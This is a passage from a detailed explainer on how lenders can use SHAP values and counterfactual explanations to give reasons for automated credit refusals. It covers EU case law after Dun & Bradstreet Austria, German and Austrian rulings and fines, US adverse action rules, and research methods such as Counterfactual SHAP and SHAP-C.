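| The reasons for her result (56, 57) | Partly: why her score differs from the average | Yes, relative to the comparison case | Partly: one change that would have been enough |
| The weight of each factor (guidelines) | Yes, relative to the reference group | Only if it includes the size of each difference | No |
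| The effect of a change in her data (62, optional) | No | No | Yes |
| The significance and consequences of the processing (Article 15(1)(h)) | No | No | No |

None of the three describes the procedure, so the lender must add that its software calculates a score from three features, compares it with a threshold of 40 and refuses everyone below it. The lender must separately state the consequences, such as whether the refusal will affect later applications.

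The first row needs care because features are not the same as personal data. The lender calculates debt share from the applicant's debt payments and income, so a wrong income figure distorts two features. A SHAP chart labelled "debt share" does not show this. Many charts also show only the largest SHAP values and group the rest as "other features", which leaves out data that the lender used.

The guidelines' phrase "aggregate level" suggests weights for applicants in general, such as the average size of each feature's SHAP value. These weights can rank features differently from an individual applicant's SHAP values. If most people's scores depend mainly on income, the general list puts income first, even for someone with an average income and very large debts. Since the Court requires an explanation of the specific result, a lender should give the applicant's individual values and include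 the general ones only as background.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

Austria's data protection act had supported the agency's silence, because it excluded access, as a rule, whenever access would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because a member state cannot fix the outcome of the balancing in advance. The GDPR protects trade secrets, but the person must still receive some information.

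A controller that believes an explanation would disclose a secret must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court (paragraphs 74 and 76). The authority or court then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. A lender can no longer decide this itself by claiming a trade secret. Richard de la Tour expected few real conflicts, since controllers do not have to disclose the algorithm to people.

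The same procedure applies to data about third parties, such as the 25 profiles that CK's expert requested. Richard de la Tour suggested giving anonymised examples instead, which could help a person understand her own result by comparison.

Contrastive explanations can easily disclose another person's data. The lender cannot tell the applicant that her colleague got the loan because of a lower debt share, since that would reveal the colleague's finances. It could instead compare her with an invented case or with the average of its reference group. The group must be large enough, because the averages of a group with only one member are that person's data.

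### What counterfactuals reveal about a model

One counterfactual reveals little about a model, but a collection of them can reveal nearly everything. Suppose the lender gives the applicant all three of the single-feature changes that would have led to approval: €7,000 more income, a debt share 14 percentage points lower, or an account four years and eight months older. Each is worth the same number of points, because each takes her exactly to the threshold. If she knows that the model is linear, she can work out the proportions between the weights:

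$$w_{\text{income}} : w_{\text{debt share}} : w_{\text{account age}} = \frac{1}{7} : -\frac{1}{14} : \frac{3}{14} = 2 : -1 : 3$$

She can now predict the lender's decision on any applicant. If the lender also tells her that she scored 26 and needed 40, she knows that €7,000 is worth 14 points and can reconstruct the complete formula. Reconstructing a linear model with 20 features would take 20 such counterfactuals.

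SHAP values are no safer to disclose, because applicants can use them to work out the model's weights. If the lender publishes the averages of its reference group, an applicant can divide her SHAP value for income, −20, by the difference between her income and the average, −10, to get the model's weight for income, 2. Without the averages, two applicants can find this weight by dividing the difference between their SHAP values for income by the difference between their incomes.

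A model made of a thousand decision trees is much harder to copy, but counterfactuals make copying it easier too. An ordinary refusal shows only that one applicant falls below the threshold, whereas a counterfactual shows a point where the decision changes. The score of such a model changes only at certain cut-off values, so the smallest sufficient change in one feature ends exactly at a cut-off. A competitor would need far more cut-offs than any one person's reply contains, but it could collect replies from many customers.

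A lender can limit the risk by giving each person only a few counterfactuals, or by rounding the figures. "With an income of €40,000, we would have approved the loan" is true and hides the exact threshold. But rounding may also mislead the applicant into thinking that €38,000 would not have been enough. If a lender thinks that even one precise counterfactual would reveal too much, it has to make that argument to the authority or court.

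### How German courts have used paragraph 62

A regional court in Bavaria applied paragraph 62 two months after the judgment. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a woman had applied to several banks for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000 and was refused each time. The court ordered the credit agency to disclose each score it had sent out, the data it had used and, for every item of data, what the score would have been without it.

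The order does not specify how to calculate a score "without" an item. If each missing value is replaced with the reference group's average, the loan applicant's score rises from 26 points to 46 without her income, 36 without her debt share and 38 without her account age. The differences of 20, 10 and 12 match her SHAP values, but only because the model is linear.

These differences no longer match the SHAP values if the lender also applies the 6-point deduction from the first section, for a low income combined with a high debt share. The applicant then scores 20. She would score 46 without her income, 36 without her debt share and 32 without her account age, which are differences of 26, 16 and 12. They add up to 54, although she is only 48 points below the average, because removing either income or debt share cancels the whole deduction. SHAP splits the deduction between those two factors,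 which gives 23, 13 and 12. A controller under an order like this one therefore cannot simply send its SHAP values.

The LG Bayreuth judges also anticipated a weakness of removing one item at a time. If an agency deducts points from anyone with at least one unpaid bill, and a person has two, removing only one bill doesn't change the score, so both would seem irrelevant. The order therefore requires the agency to group similar items that have no effect individually and to state the score without the whole group.

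In the court's view, this information would help the woman avoid behaviour that lowers her score, while a mathematical formula would be useless to her and valuable to the agency's competitors. The court saw no sign that outsiders could rebuild the system from the answers, and thought the agency's market position depended more on the many customers who supply it with data. It is plausible that one person's reply would not allow outsiders to rebuild the system, but the court did not consider what someone could learn by pooling many people's replies. It also awarded the woman €3,000, partly for the powerlessness she felt at not knowing which data counted against her.

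On 19 November 2025, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden gave even more detailed instructions in the case that had led to the SCHUFA judgment, as reported in PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The applicant had sought a €5,000 loan in 2018 and had no negative entries on file. SCHUFA gave him a score of 85.96 percent, which the bank classed as a "significantly increased to high risk".

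The court required SCHUFA to name the data it had used, rank them by their influence on the score and explain why they help predict repayment. SCHUFA must also explain how changes in individual data would alter the score, and why 85.96 percent counted as a high risk. It may keep its formulas, exact coefficients and statistical comparison groups secret. SHAP values are well suited to ranking the data, and counterfactuals to showing how changes would alter the score. Neither explains why a feature predicts repayment. To explain that, SCHUFA would have to draw on its statistics about past borrowers.

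SCHUFA's claim to secrecy had also become harder to defend. According to PPC Land, in April 2025 it had announced a new score with twelve published criteria in place of more than 250 possible factors, so that consumers could add up their own points. The court saw no plausible reason to withhold an explanation of the old score. It let Hesse's data protection authority choose the means of enforcement and allowed an appeal.

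Other German courts have been more protective of credit agencies. One judgment, summarised in the case-law database Gesetze Bayern (2025), treated a score's parameters and weights as trade secrets that the agency did not have to disclose. According to another entry in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Higher Regional Court of Nuremberg, hearing the appeal in June 2025, required the person affected to prove that an automated decision had been made. The Bayreuth court had presumed that companies which pay for a score rely on it, unless the agency proves otherwise. A third ruling in Gesetze Bayern (2025) also allowed an agency to keep its algorithm secret. After Dun & Bradstreet, an agency can still withhold its algorithm, but it can no longer justify withholding the explanation with a general reference to trade secrets.

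### Austrian decisions and German fines

Within two weeks, the Austrian authority warned the financial services industry in a circular that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough and that the answer must deal with the person's own case (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The circular mentioned the information in paragraph 62 as one option. Companies that claim a trade secret would have to submit the material to the authority, and failing to explain or cooperate could lead to a fine.

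On 28 May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to a complaint from 2018, separate from CK's. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the credit agency had sent the complainant a three-page reply and denied making automated decisions. The proceedings revealed that the agency had supplied companies with scores indicating that his creditworthiness was very good. The agency invoked trade secrets but never specified them, and it did not submit the material for review despite repeated requests. The court rejected the trade-secret claim and gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

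In September 2025 the Austrian authority decided a case about the credit agency KSV1870 and the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, both named in PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. The decision, published by the privacy organisation noyb (2025), required the agency to disclose the data used, the statistical principles and the importance of each input, again within four weeks. SHAP values are one way to express the importance of each input, though the authority did not prescribe a method.

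German regulators have fined lenders for explaining too little to applicants. On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner reported a €492,000 fine against a financial company that had automatically refused credit card applications from people with good credit standing (Clyde & Co, *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine*, 2025). When applicants asked for reasons, the company answered with boilerplate (datenschutz notizen, *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*). Berlin's regulator had already fined a bank €300,000 in May 2023 for not properly explaining an automated credit card refusal (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision*). A lender that computes SHAP values for its own checks but sends every customer the same standard text also risks a fine.

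Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited these claims. On 11 June 2026 it overturned a ruling in favour of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had thought it enough that the score could have influenced a decision about him. The higher court held that the right covers only a score behind an actual decision, and the lower court had not established that there was such a decision. It would therefore help someone seeking an explanation from a credit agency to keep the refusal letter and find out which company requested the score, and when.

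## Explaining why the person was refused rather than approved

A refused applicant has a right to the reasons for her own result, but neither the GDPR nor the Court of Justice prescribes a method for finding them. A lender that uses SHAP values can produce a contrastive explanation in five steps:

1. Name the alternative outcome. For a refused loan this is usually approval, but it could be a larger loan or a lower interest rate.
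2. Choose a reference group that represents the alternative, such as applicants whom the lender approved.
3. Put features that describe the same thing into one group.
4. Compute the applicant's SHAP values against the reference group.
5. Report the features or groups that count most against her, and say with whom the lender compared her.

Most of the difficulty is in the second step, because the choice of reference group can change which reason comes first.

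### How the reference group changes the reasons

The first section compared the loan applicant with the average applicant. Income counted most against her, with a SHAP value of −20. She might reply that she never expected the lender to treat her like someone who earns €10,000 more.

Suppose the lender compares her with approved applicants whose finances resemble hers. On average they earn €31,000, spend 29 percent of it on debt payments and have five-year-old accounts, which gives a score of 48. Her SHAP values are now −2 for income, −11 for debt share and −9 for account age. They add up to −22, which is her score of 26 minus their 48. Debt share is now the main reason and income hardly matters, although the model, her data and the decision have not changed.

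| Compared with | Score | Income | Debt share | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant (40, 30, 6) | 68 | −20 | −10 | −12 |
| Similar approved applicants (31, 29, 5) | 48 | −2 | −11 | −9 |
| An ideal applicant (100, 0, 20) | 260 | −140 | −40 | −54 |

In the last row, the lender compares her with an ideal applicant. Income then dominates, mostly because incomes can rise so far above hers. With this reference point, nearly every refused applicant would get the same leading reason, even those one late payment away from approval. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the American bank Wells Fargo, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe it as common practice to choose a reference point at or near the best values of every feature. They think a percentile such as the median is more reasonable.

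If the reference group includes refused applicants, a reason for refusal can appear to have helped the applicant. For example, if the group's average debt share were 45 percent, her 40 percent would get a SHAP value of +5, even though debt is the main difference between her and similar people who got the loan. An explanation of why she was refused rather than approved should therefore compare her only with people whom the lender's own rule approves. People who repaid earlier loans are not a good substitute because some would score below the threshold today.

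### Counterfactual SHAP

In 2022, Albini and colleagues turned the comparison with similar approved people into a general method called Counterfactual SHAP. It compares each refused person with her own reference group of counterfactuals. In their tests, these were the 100 records most similar to hers among those in the training data that the model would have approved. The rest of the calculation is ordinary SHAP, so the values still add up to the difference between her score and the group's average score.

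Albini and colleagues measure similarity by converting each feature to a percentile rank and adding up the differences. An income at the 40th percentile is then 0.15 away from one at the 55th. This makes euros comparable with years, but it gives features that the model barely uses as much weight as the ones it relies on.

The nearest approved people usually score somewhat above the threshold, so the SHAP values add up to more than the applicant's shortfall. Albini and colleagues also tried moving each neighbour along a straight line towards the refused person until the score reached the threshold. In the loan example, the average neighbour then has an income of about €30,600, a debt share of 33 percent and an account age of 3.9 years. The applicant's SHAP values become −1.3, −7 and −5.7, which add up to −14, exactly her shortfall. The match is only approximate in models made of decision trees,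 because their scores change in jumps. In their tests, this variant did about as well as the original.

Counterfactual SHAP also adds a sign to each feature to show which way to move it:

$$\tau_i = \operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D(x)}[x'_i] - x_i\bigr)$$

Here *x* is the refused person and *D(x)* is her reference group. The sign is +1 if the group's average is higher than her value and −1 if it is lower. The loan applicant gets +1 for income, −1 for debt share and +1 for account age. The sign does not show the size of the difference. It can also mislead if some of the approved neighbours have values well above hers and others well below, because their average may be a value that the model would not approve.

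### Testing whether the values lead to approval

Albini and colleagues needed a way to compare these explanations with ordinary SHAP values, so they defined "counterfactual-ability". It measures how cheaply a person could reverse the decision if she followed the explanation. They assume that she changes only the *k* features that count most against her, moves each in the direction of its sign, and keeps going until the model approves her. If *Q* stands for a feature's percentile rank, her path is

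$$Q(x'_i) = Q(x_i) + \lambda\, w_i\, \tau_i$$

where λ is her total effort and *w* is how she divides it among the *k* features. In one version she divides it in proportion to the SHAP values, and in another at random, since people differ in what they find easy to change. The cost is the sum of the percentile shifts at the first point of approval, and counterfactual-ability is minus that cost.

Suppose the loan applicant changes one feature to get approved. Comparing her with the average applicant points to income, which she would have to raise to €37,000. Comparing her with similar approved applicants points to debt share, which she would have to cut to 26 percent. If the raise would take her past 20 percent of applicants and the debt reduction past 30 percent, the counterfactual-abilities are −0.2 and −0.3, so the ordinary SHAP values score better in this example. The comparison with similar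 approved applicants shows where she differs from them, but the smallest change that would get her approved may be in another feature.

The tests used American home equity credit lines (HELOC), Lending Club loans, and ratings of wine quality, with up to 4,000 refused cases from each. The table compares Counterfactual SHAP with the strongest alternative, SHAP values computed against a sample of cases the model approves. Each number is the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP led to a smaller change, minus the percentage in which it led to a larger one.

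| Features the person may change | HELOC | Lending Club | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | +7.9 |
| 3 | +6.3 | +5.0 | +15.2 |
| 5 | +6.4 | +17.1 | +9.7 |

Counterfactual SHAP was better when people could change several features, but slightly worse on both credit datasets when they could change only one. Groups of 10 to 100 neighbours worked best. The result for five features on HELOC fell to −31.7 with a single neighbour, and the result for wine fell to −37.0 with 1,000.

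These gains may not all come from the reference group. Ordinary SHAP values don't indicate which way to change a feature, so Albini and colleagues gave each feature the same direction for everyone, based on its overall correlation with the outcome, whereas Counterfactual SHAP used directions chosen for each person. The experiment also involved no actual applicants, and Albini and colleagues acknowledge that people's reactions to explanations are hard to predict. The experiment supports comparing people with similar approved cases, but it is weak evidence that an applicant who reads the explanation will do better.

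### Explaining the score or the decision

SHAP values normally divide up the score, so they ignore the threshold. A lender can instead divide up the decision by counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. In the loan example, suppose one reference person has the averages of the similar approved group. With the applicant's income, she would score 46 and still get the loan. With the applicant's debt share she would score 37, and with the applicant's account age 39, so either would get her refused. Whichever of those two features comes first in the Shapley calculation therefore accounts for the whole change from approval to refusal. Debt share and account age each get −1/2, and income gets 0.

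Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, used this version to connect SHAP with a simpler way of ranking features, which counts how often each one changes across a set of counterfactuals. They proved that the two give shares of the same size under three conditions:

- The SHAP values explain the decision and use the counterfactuals as the reference group.
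- Each counterfactual has one unit of credit, which its changed features share equally.
- Every counterfactual is irreducible, so the decision reverses only if all of its changes happen together.

If a counterfactual is irreducible, undoing any one of its changes brings back the refusal. So in every ordering of the features in the Shapley calculation, the first changed feature to return to the applicant's value gets all the credit. Each of the *c* changed features comes first equally often, so each gets 1/*c* of the credit, the same share as in the count.

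The reference person in the loan example differs from the applicant in all three features, so simple counting gives each feature 1/3. But the €1,000 difference in income is unnecessary, because a debt share of 29 percent and a five-year-old account would have been enough for 46 points. Without the income change, the counterfactual is irreducible, and counting gives debt share and account age 1/2 each, as SHAP does. A lender that ranks reasons by how often they appear in counterfactuals should therefore remove unnecessary changes first. Otherwise it may report a feature that had no effect on the outcome.

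In experiments with 1,000 cases from each of three datasets, Albini and colleagues compared the rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means identical order. Switching from the score to the decision changed the rankings little, with correlations of 0.89 for ordinary counterfactuals and 0.94 to 0.97 for irreducible ones. Changing the comparison cases from ordinary to irreducible counterfactuals had a larger effect on the SHAP rankings (0.43 to 0.84) and the largest on the rankings by counts (0.03 to 0.77).

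Explaining the decision instead of the score accounts for the approval threshold but loses detail. The applicant no longer sees that her debt share lowered her score more than her account age did. A lender can rank the reasons by their SHAP values for the score and check them against the SHAP values for the decision, since a feature can have a large SHAP value for the score without affecting the decision.

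### Probabilities and log-odds

Many credit models calculate the probability *p* of default from a sum that gives the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). SHAP can explain either the probability or the log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) shows why the choice matters with an example of two people whose log-odds are 0 and 4. Their average log-odds of 2 corresponds to a default probability of 88 percent, but their individual probabilities, 50 and 98 percent, average 74 percent. The starting point of the explanation therefore depends on whether the lender averages the reference group's log-odds or its probabilities.

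Nair and colleagues prefer log-odds because models tend to be simpler on that scale. The order of the reasons is the same in log-odds as in probability if the features do not interact and the reference group has one member. Otherwise the order can change, so a lender should use the same scale for every applicant.

### Features that belong together

The SHAP calculation mixes the applicant's values with those of the reference group, and some of the mixtures are impossible. A credit record may contain a card's limit, its balance and the percentage of the limit in use. If the calculation replaces the balance but not the percentage, the three figures are inconsistent. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by grouping linked fields into blocks and replacing each block as a whole. This also saves computation, since six blocks need only 64 model evaluations for each reference person.

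The lender has to form the blocks before it computes the SHAP values, because adding up the values of individual features can give a different answer. Suppose the loan model deducts 6 extra points from people who do badly on all three of income, debt share and account age. Each feature would get −2, so the values for income and debt share would add up to −4. If income and debt share form one block, the block and account age get −3 each. The standard output of SHAP software for tree models lists values for individual features, so a lender generally cannot get block values by adding them up.

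Income and debt share are good candidates for a block, because the lender calculates debt share from income. Compared with similar approved applicants, the block gets −13 and account age gets −9. But a reason such as "your income and debts" is vague and hides the fact that nearly all of the −13 comes from debt. The lender can be more specific by telling the applicant that she pays €12,000 a year on her debts, while someone with the group's average figures pays about €9,000.

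Blocks do not help with features that merely tend to go together, such as late payments and heavy card use. Once a lender knows about an applicant's late payments, her card use may add little information about her risk of default, yet the model may still deduct many points for it. Sudjianto and Burakov measure the added information separately from the deduction. Their "conditional weight of evidence" is the change in the log-odds of default when the lender learns one block after all the others. If the estimated risk rises from 10 to 20 percent, the odds increase by a factor of 2.25 and the weight is log 2.25, or 0.81. They emphasise that this weight is not a reason for a refusal. An applicant who asks why she was refused needs to know what the model deducted points for, even if the deduction was poorly justified.

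### American adverse action notices

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and much of the work on SHAP-based reasons comes from there. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to a statement of the "principal reasons", known as an adverse action notice. According to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, these notices are meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

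According to the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not omit a principal reason, but it need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice is less informative than the explanation required in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which must also cover the procedure. A European lender therefore cannot simply adopt an American list of reasons.

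The interpretation does not require a particular method but gives two examples. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average of all applicants. For a linear model, these differences are the SHAP values. In the loan example, comparison with all applicants gives income as the leading reason, if the first reference group represents them. Comparison with applicants at or just above the passing score would probably give debt share, if they resemble the similar approved group. A notice giving either reason would follow an official example.

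Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference point near the approval threshold, because the notice should show the applicant where she fell short of qualifying. Nair and colleagues' method allows this, although their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. They also considered using the closest point at which the applicant would have been approved, but saw two difficulties. The lender only estimates the approval boundary from data, and it may struggle to explain to customers why each has a different reference point.

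Shanklin and colleagues are less convinced that Shapley shares identify the principal reasons. In their example, a short credit history and high card use together lower an applicant's log-odds of approval by 4 points, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments reduce them by 3 points and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. SHAP assigns 2 points each to the short history and high card use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the card use alone would recover all 4 points, and if that figure was a mistake, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not fully solve the problem, because it misses penalties that apply when either of two factors is bad. The Bayreuth court's order to group similar items addresses the same problem.

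### Reasons from gradient-boosted models

In an October 2026 paper, Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much it matters which approved applicants a refused applicant is compared with. They simulated credit records, trained a gradient-boosted model and refused the riskiest 20 percent. In each of five runs, they explained 400 refusals by comparing each refused applicant with 50 people who had just passed. One version chose the 50 at random from those who had just passed. The other chose the 50 most similar to the applicant, judged by how often the model's decision trees sorted both into the same final branch.

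The leading reason differed between the two versions for 32 percent of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the simulation's true risk formula changed the leading reason for only about 7 percent. So changing one setting in the explanation software could affect a lender's stated reasons more than an expensive improvement in the model's accuracy.

One simulated applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53 percent of her card limit. The random group also used 53 percent on average, but only about half of them had ever paid late. Compared with that group, her late payment counted for −1.87 and her card use for +0.07. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, and they used only 27 percent of their limits. Compared with them, her late payment counted for only −0.61, and card use became the leading reason at −1.14. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the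 change was unusually large. The simulation also deliberately included strong interactions, so the 32 percent may not hold for a real lender. They did not compare the two versions on actual refusal letters.

The case also shows a weakness of reference groups that resemble the applicant, including those in Counterfactual SHAP. The more closely the group matches her on a feature, the less that feature can count against her. If everyone in the group had as many overdue accounts as she did, late payment would not appear among the reasons for her refusal, even if the model had deducted many points for it. A lender could therefore hide an embarrassing reason by choosing a group that matches her on that feature.

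### The state of the American guidance

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees these notices, issued two circulars on the use of algorithms. As the CFPB (2025) explains in an archived statement, lenders had to give specific reasons even if a complex model made those reasons hard to identify. They also could not tick reasons on a sample checklist that did not reflect why they had refused the applicant.

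Both circulars were among the 67 guidance documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, advises lawyers on how they can still use the withdrawn documents in court. Shanklin and colleagues report that a 2026 rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its results, but left the notice requirements in place. American lenders must still give accurate principal reasons, whatever model they use, because the statute and the official interpretation still apply and the duty never depended on the circulars.

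### What to record

A lender that can choose the reference group after seeing the result can often choose the reason too. It should therefore fix the rule for selecting the group in advance, apply it to everyone who receives the same type of decision, and write down why the rule suits the question. For each refusal, it should keep:

- the version of the model, the threshold and the applicant's data at the time of the decision
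- the alternative outcome and the rule that selected the reference group, including the features and distance used to judge similarity
- the size of the group, the period its records come from, its average score and its average for each feature
- whether the values explain the score, the probability, the log-odds or the decision
- the blocks of features and all SHAP values, including those left out of the letter.

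The lender should also repeat the calculation with at least one other defensible comparison group and note whether the leading reason changes. If it does, the lender can give both reasons in the letter and state which comparison produced each. The loan applicant would then learn that the leading reason was her debts when she was compared with similar people who got the loan, but her income when she was compared with applicants in general. If she later complains, the authority can check both statements against the file.

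## Using SHAP values to find changes that would have reversed the decision

An applicant who learns that her debts counted most against her still does not know how much smaller they would have to be for the decision to change. She cannot calculate this from the SHAP values, and people are bad at guessing it. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports a study in which crowd workers answered counterfactual questions about a model. Those who saw SHAP values did no better than random guessing. Several of those who saw explanations from LIME, which approximates the model around one record with a simple linear formula, learned to answer accurately.

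The lender therefore has to find the change by running the model on altered versions of her data. SHAP values can help the lender choose which features to alter first.

### Rathi's pipeline

The pipeline that Rathi published in 2019, the first of its kind, starts from a record, the class that the model assigned to it (P) and the class that the person wanted instead (Q), and has three stages:

1. It computes a separate set of SHAP values for each class.
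2. It answers "Why P?" with the features that have positive SHAP values for P, and "Why not Q?" with those that have negative SHAP values for Q.
3. It takes the 50 training records nearest to the person's and copies from each one the values of all the features that count against Q. Every mixture that the model assigns to Q is a counterfactual. If none of the 50 works, the pipeline tries 100 neighbours, then 150, and so on.

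For a loan, the second stage adds little because there are only two outcomes. Whatever raises the probability of refusal lowers the probability of approval by the same amount, so each feature's SHAP values for the two classes are equal in size and opposite in sign. "Why refused?" and "Why not approved?" therefore get the same list of features. With three or more classes the lists can differ, but a feature that favours P may favour Q just as much, in which case it does not explain why the outcome was P rather than Q.

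The third stage works poorly for the loan applicant. Her SHAP values relative to the average applicant are −20, −10 and −12, so all three features count against approval and the pipeline copies them all from a neighbour. Suppose that neighbour earns €31,000, spends 29 percent of it on debt payments and has a five-year-old account. The "mixture" is then this neighbour's record, which scores 48. Sending it to her would disclose another customer's finances. The record also includes a €1,000 pay rise that she does not need.

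The pipeline can also leave out a feature that could have reversed the decision if changed. If the reference group had heavier debts than the applicant, her debt share would get a positive SHAP value and the pipeline would never change it, even though a debt share of 26 percent would have been enough for approval. Rathi concedes that searching only the adverse features may miss the closest counterfactual.

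### The results on flowers, wine and phones

Rathi tested the pipeline on three public datasets: one on wine quality, one on mobile phones, and Iris, which contains measurements of flowers from three species. To explain why the model put one Iris flower in class 0 rather than class 1, the pipeline identified petal width as the main influence for class 0 and petal length as the main influence against class 1.

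The list of counterfactuals for this flower has eight entries, and the first is the original record. The algorithm as printed keeps only mixtures that the model assigns to the desired class, and the model cannot have assigned the same record to both classes, so either the program or the list contains an error. The other seven entries change only the petal length, from 1.4 centimetres to values between 3.0 and 4.0. The entry with the shortest petal length is the most useful of these, but the pipeline returns all of them without marking it.

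The table gives the number of counterfactuals for each dataset and model. The percentages are the share of counterfactuals that also occur as records in the dataset.

| Model | Iris | Wine | Mobile phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 472 (14.4%) | 7,018 (0%) | 18,299 (0%) |
| Random forest | 446 (33.9%) | 9,781 (2.1%) | 17,619 (0%) |
| Neural network | 438 (15.3%) | 8,426 (0.1%) | 17,414 (0%) |
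| Nearest neighbours | 452 (30.5%) | 6,746 (1.1%) | 22,933 (0.1%) |

Rathi treats a low percentage as a success because the pipeline found points that a search through existing records would have missed. But a counterfactual that matches a real record has the advantage that at least one real case has that combination of values. A low percentage is also easy to achieve, because the phone data have 21 features and a mixture of two records with that many features will almost never match a third.

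The totals are no better as a measure of quality, because a pipeline can return thirty counterfactuals per phone without finding a good one. Dividing the phone totals by the reported averages gives about 600 records for three of the models but about 1,200 for nearest neighbours, so that model's higher total comes from a larger number of records.

Rathi calls the counterfactuals realistic but did not measure how far they are from the original records, how many features they change, or whether anyone could make the changes. The experiment therefore shows that the pipeline usually finds a counterfactual, but not whether a refused applicant could use it.

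### Copying one value at a time

Wiratunga, Wijekoon and colleagues (2021), in *DisCERN*, avoid many of the unnecessary changes with a simple modification. They find the nearest record that the model puts in the other class, rank the features by SHAP or LIME, and copy the neighbour's values into the person's record one at a time in that order. They run the model after each step and stop as soon as the class changes. This always succeeds, because in the worst case the person's record ends up identical to the neighbour's.

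The result depends on how the features are ranked. Suppose the loan applicant's nearest approved neighbour again has an income of 31, a debt share of 29 and an account age of 5. SHAP values computed against similar approved applicants rank debt share first, then account age, then income. Copying the neighbour's debt share brings her to 37 points and adding the account age brings her to 46, so the search stops after two changes.

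Income ranks first when SHAP values are computed against the average applicant. Copying the neighbour's income brings the applicant's score to 28, adding the account age brings it to 37, and adding the debt share brings it to 48, which is finally over the threshold. She would be given three changes instead of two, because the ranking reflects her distance from the average applicant but the new values come from the neighbour.

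*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) reports experiments in which SHAP values computed separately from the counterfactual could lead to counterproductive changes. The proposed method takes a counterfactual found by other means and computes Shapley values using that counterfactual as the reference point. It then draws a limited number of features at random, favouring those with larger Shapley values, and changes only the selected features. Across four datasets, twelve models and five ways of finding the initial counterfactuals, this achieved the same effect with 26 to 45 percent of the original changes.

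In the loan example, the neighbour's record is the initial counterfactual, and the Shapley values relative to it are −2 for income, −11 for debt share and −9 for account age. If the method draws two different features, it picks debt share and account age about three times in four. Any other pair leaves the applicant below 40, so the lender has to check the decision after each draw and draw again if it hasn't changed.

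A lender can also remove unnecessary changes from a counterfactual without using Shapley values. Albini and colleagues point out that every counterfactual, whatever method produced it, contains an irreducible one. To find it, the lender runs the model on each smaller combination of the changes and keeps the smallest one that still leads to approval. A counterfactual with five changes has only 30 smaller combinations.

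### Removing features in order of SHAP value

Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, used SHAP rankings on records with thousands of possible features, such as films watched, of which only a few apply to any one person. In their running example, a model classifies a user named Sam as male. The counterfactual is a set of films that, if removed from Sam's record, would have changed that classification.

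The obvious way to find the smallest set is to remove each film in turn, then every pair, then every group of three. For a user with 34 films, the smallest set contained six, and this search took almost two hours. Ramon and colleagues' alternative, SHAP-C, needs only a few steps:

1. Compute SHAP values for the films the user has watched, with "not watched" as the reference value.
2. Remove the film that contributes most to the prediction and run the model again.
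3. If the class has not changed, remove the second film as well, then the third, and give up after 30.

LIME-C does the same with a ranking from LIME. Ramon and colleagues compared both with SEDC, an older method by Martens and Provost that doesn't use a ranking. SEDC first tries removing each film alone. If no single removal changes the class, it keeps the removal that moved the score furthest and tries removing each of the remaining films as well. The tests covered ten behavioural datasets and three text datasets, with a linear and a nonlinear model for each.

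| | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases explained, linear models | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| Cases explained, nonlinear models | 88.5% | 91.8% | 89.3% |
| Median number of features removed, Facebook data, nonlinear | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Median number of features removed, Libimseti data, nonlinear | 2 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Time per explanation | 0–212 seconds | 0–9 seconds | 0–9 seconds |

The SHAP ranking clearly helps identify which features to remove. On the Libimseti data, which come from a dating site, finding a counterfactual for the linear model took a median of 29 removals in random order, compared with 3 for SHAP-C. But SEDC did as well as SHAP-C or better on most linear models, and its median time was under a second on every dataset. It had trouble with nonlinear models in which no single removal affects the score, because it then has to pick a feature at random. In those cases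 it often reached its limit of 50 rounds before finding a counterfactual.

The number of model runs helps explain the times. SHAP-C uses 5,000 runs to estimate the SHAP values, however short the explanation is. Without backtracking, SEDC needs 490 runs to remove five films out of 100 and 6,465 to remove 30 out of 230. A SHAP ranking therefore saves time mainly for people with many features and long explanations.

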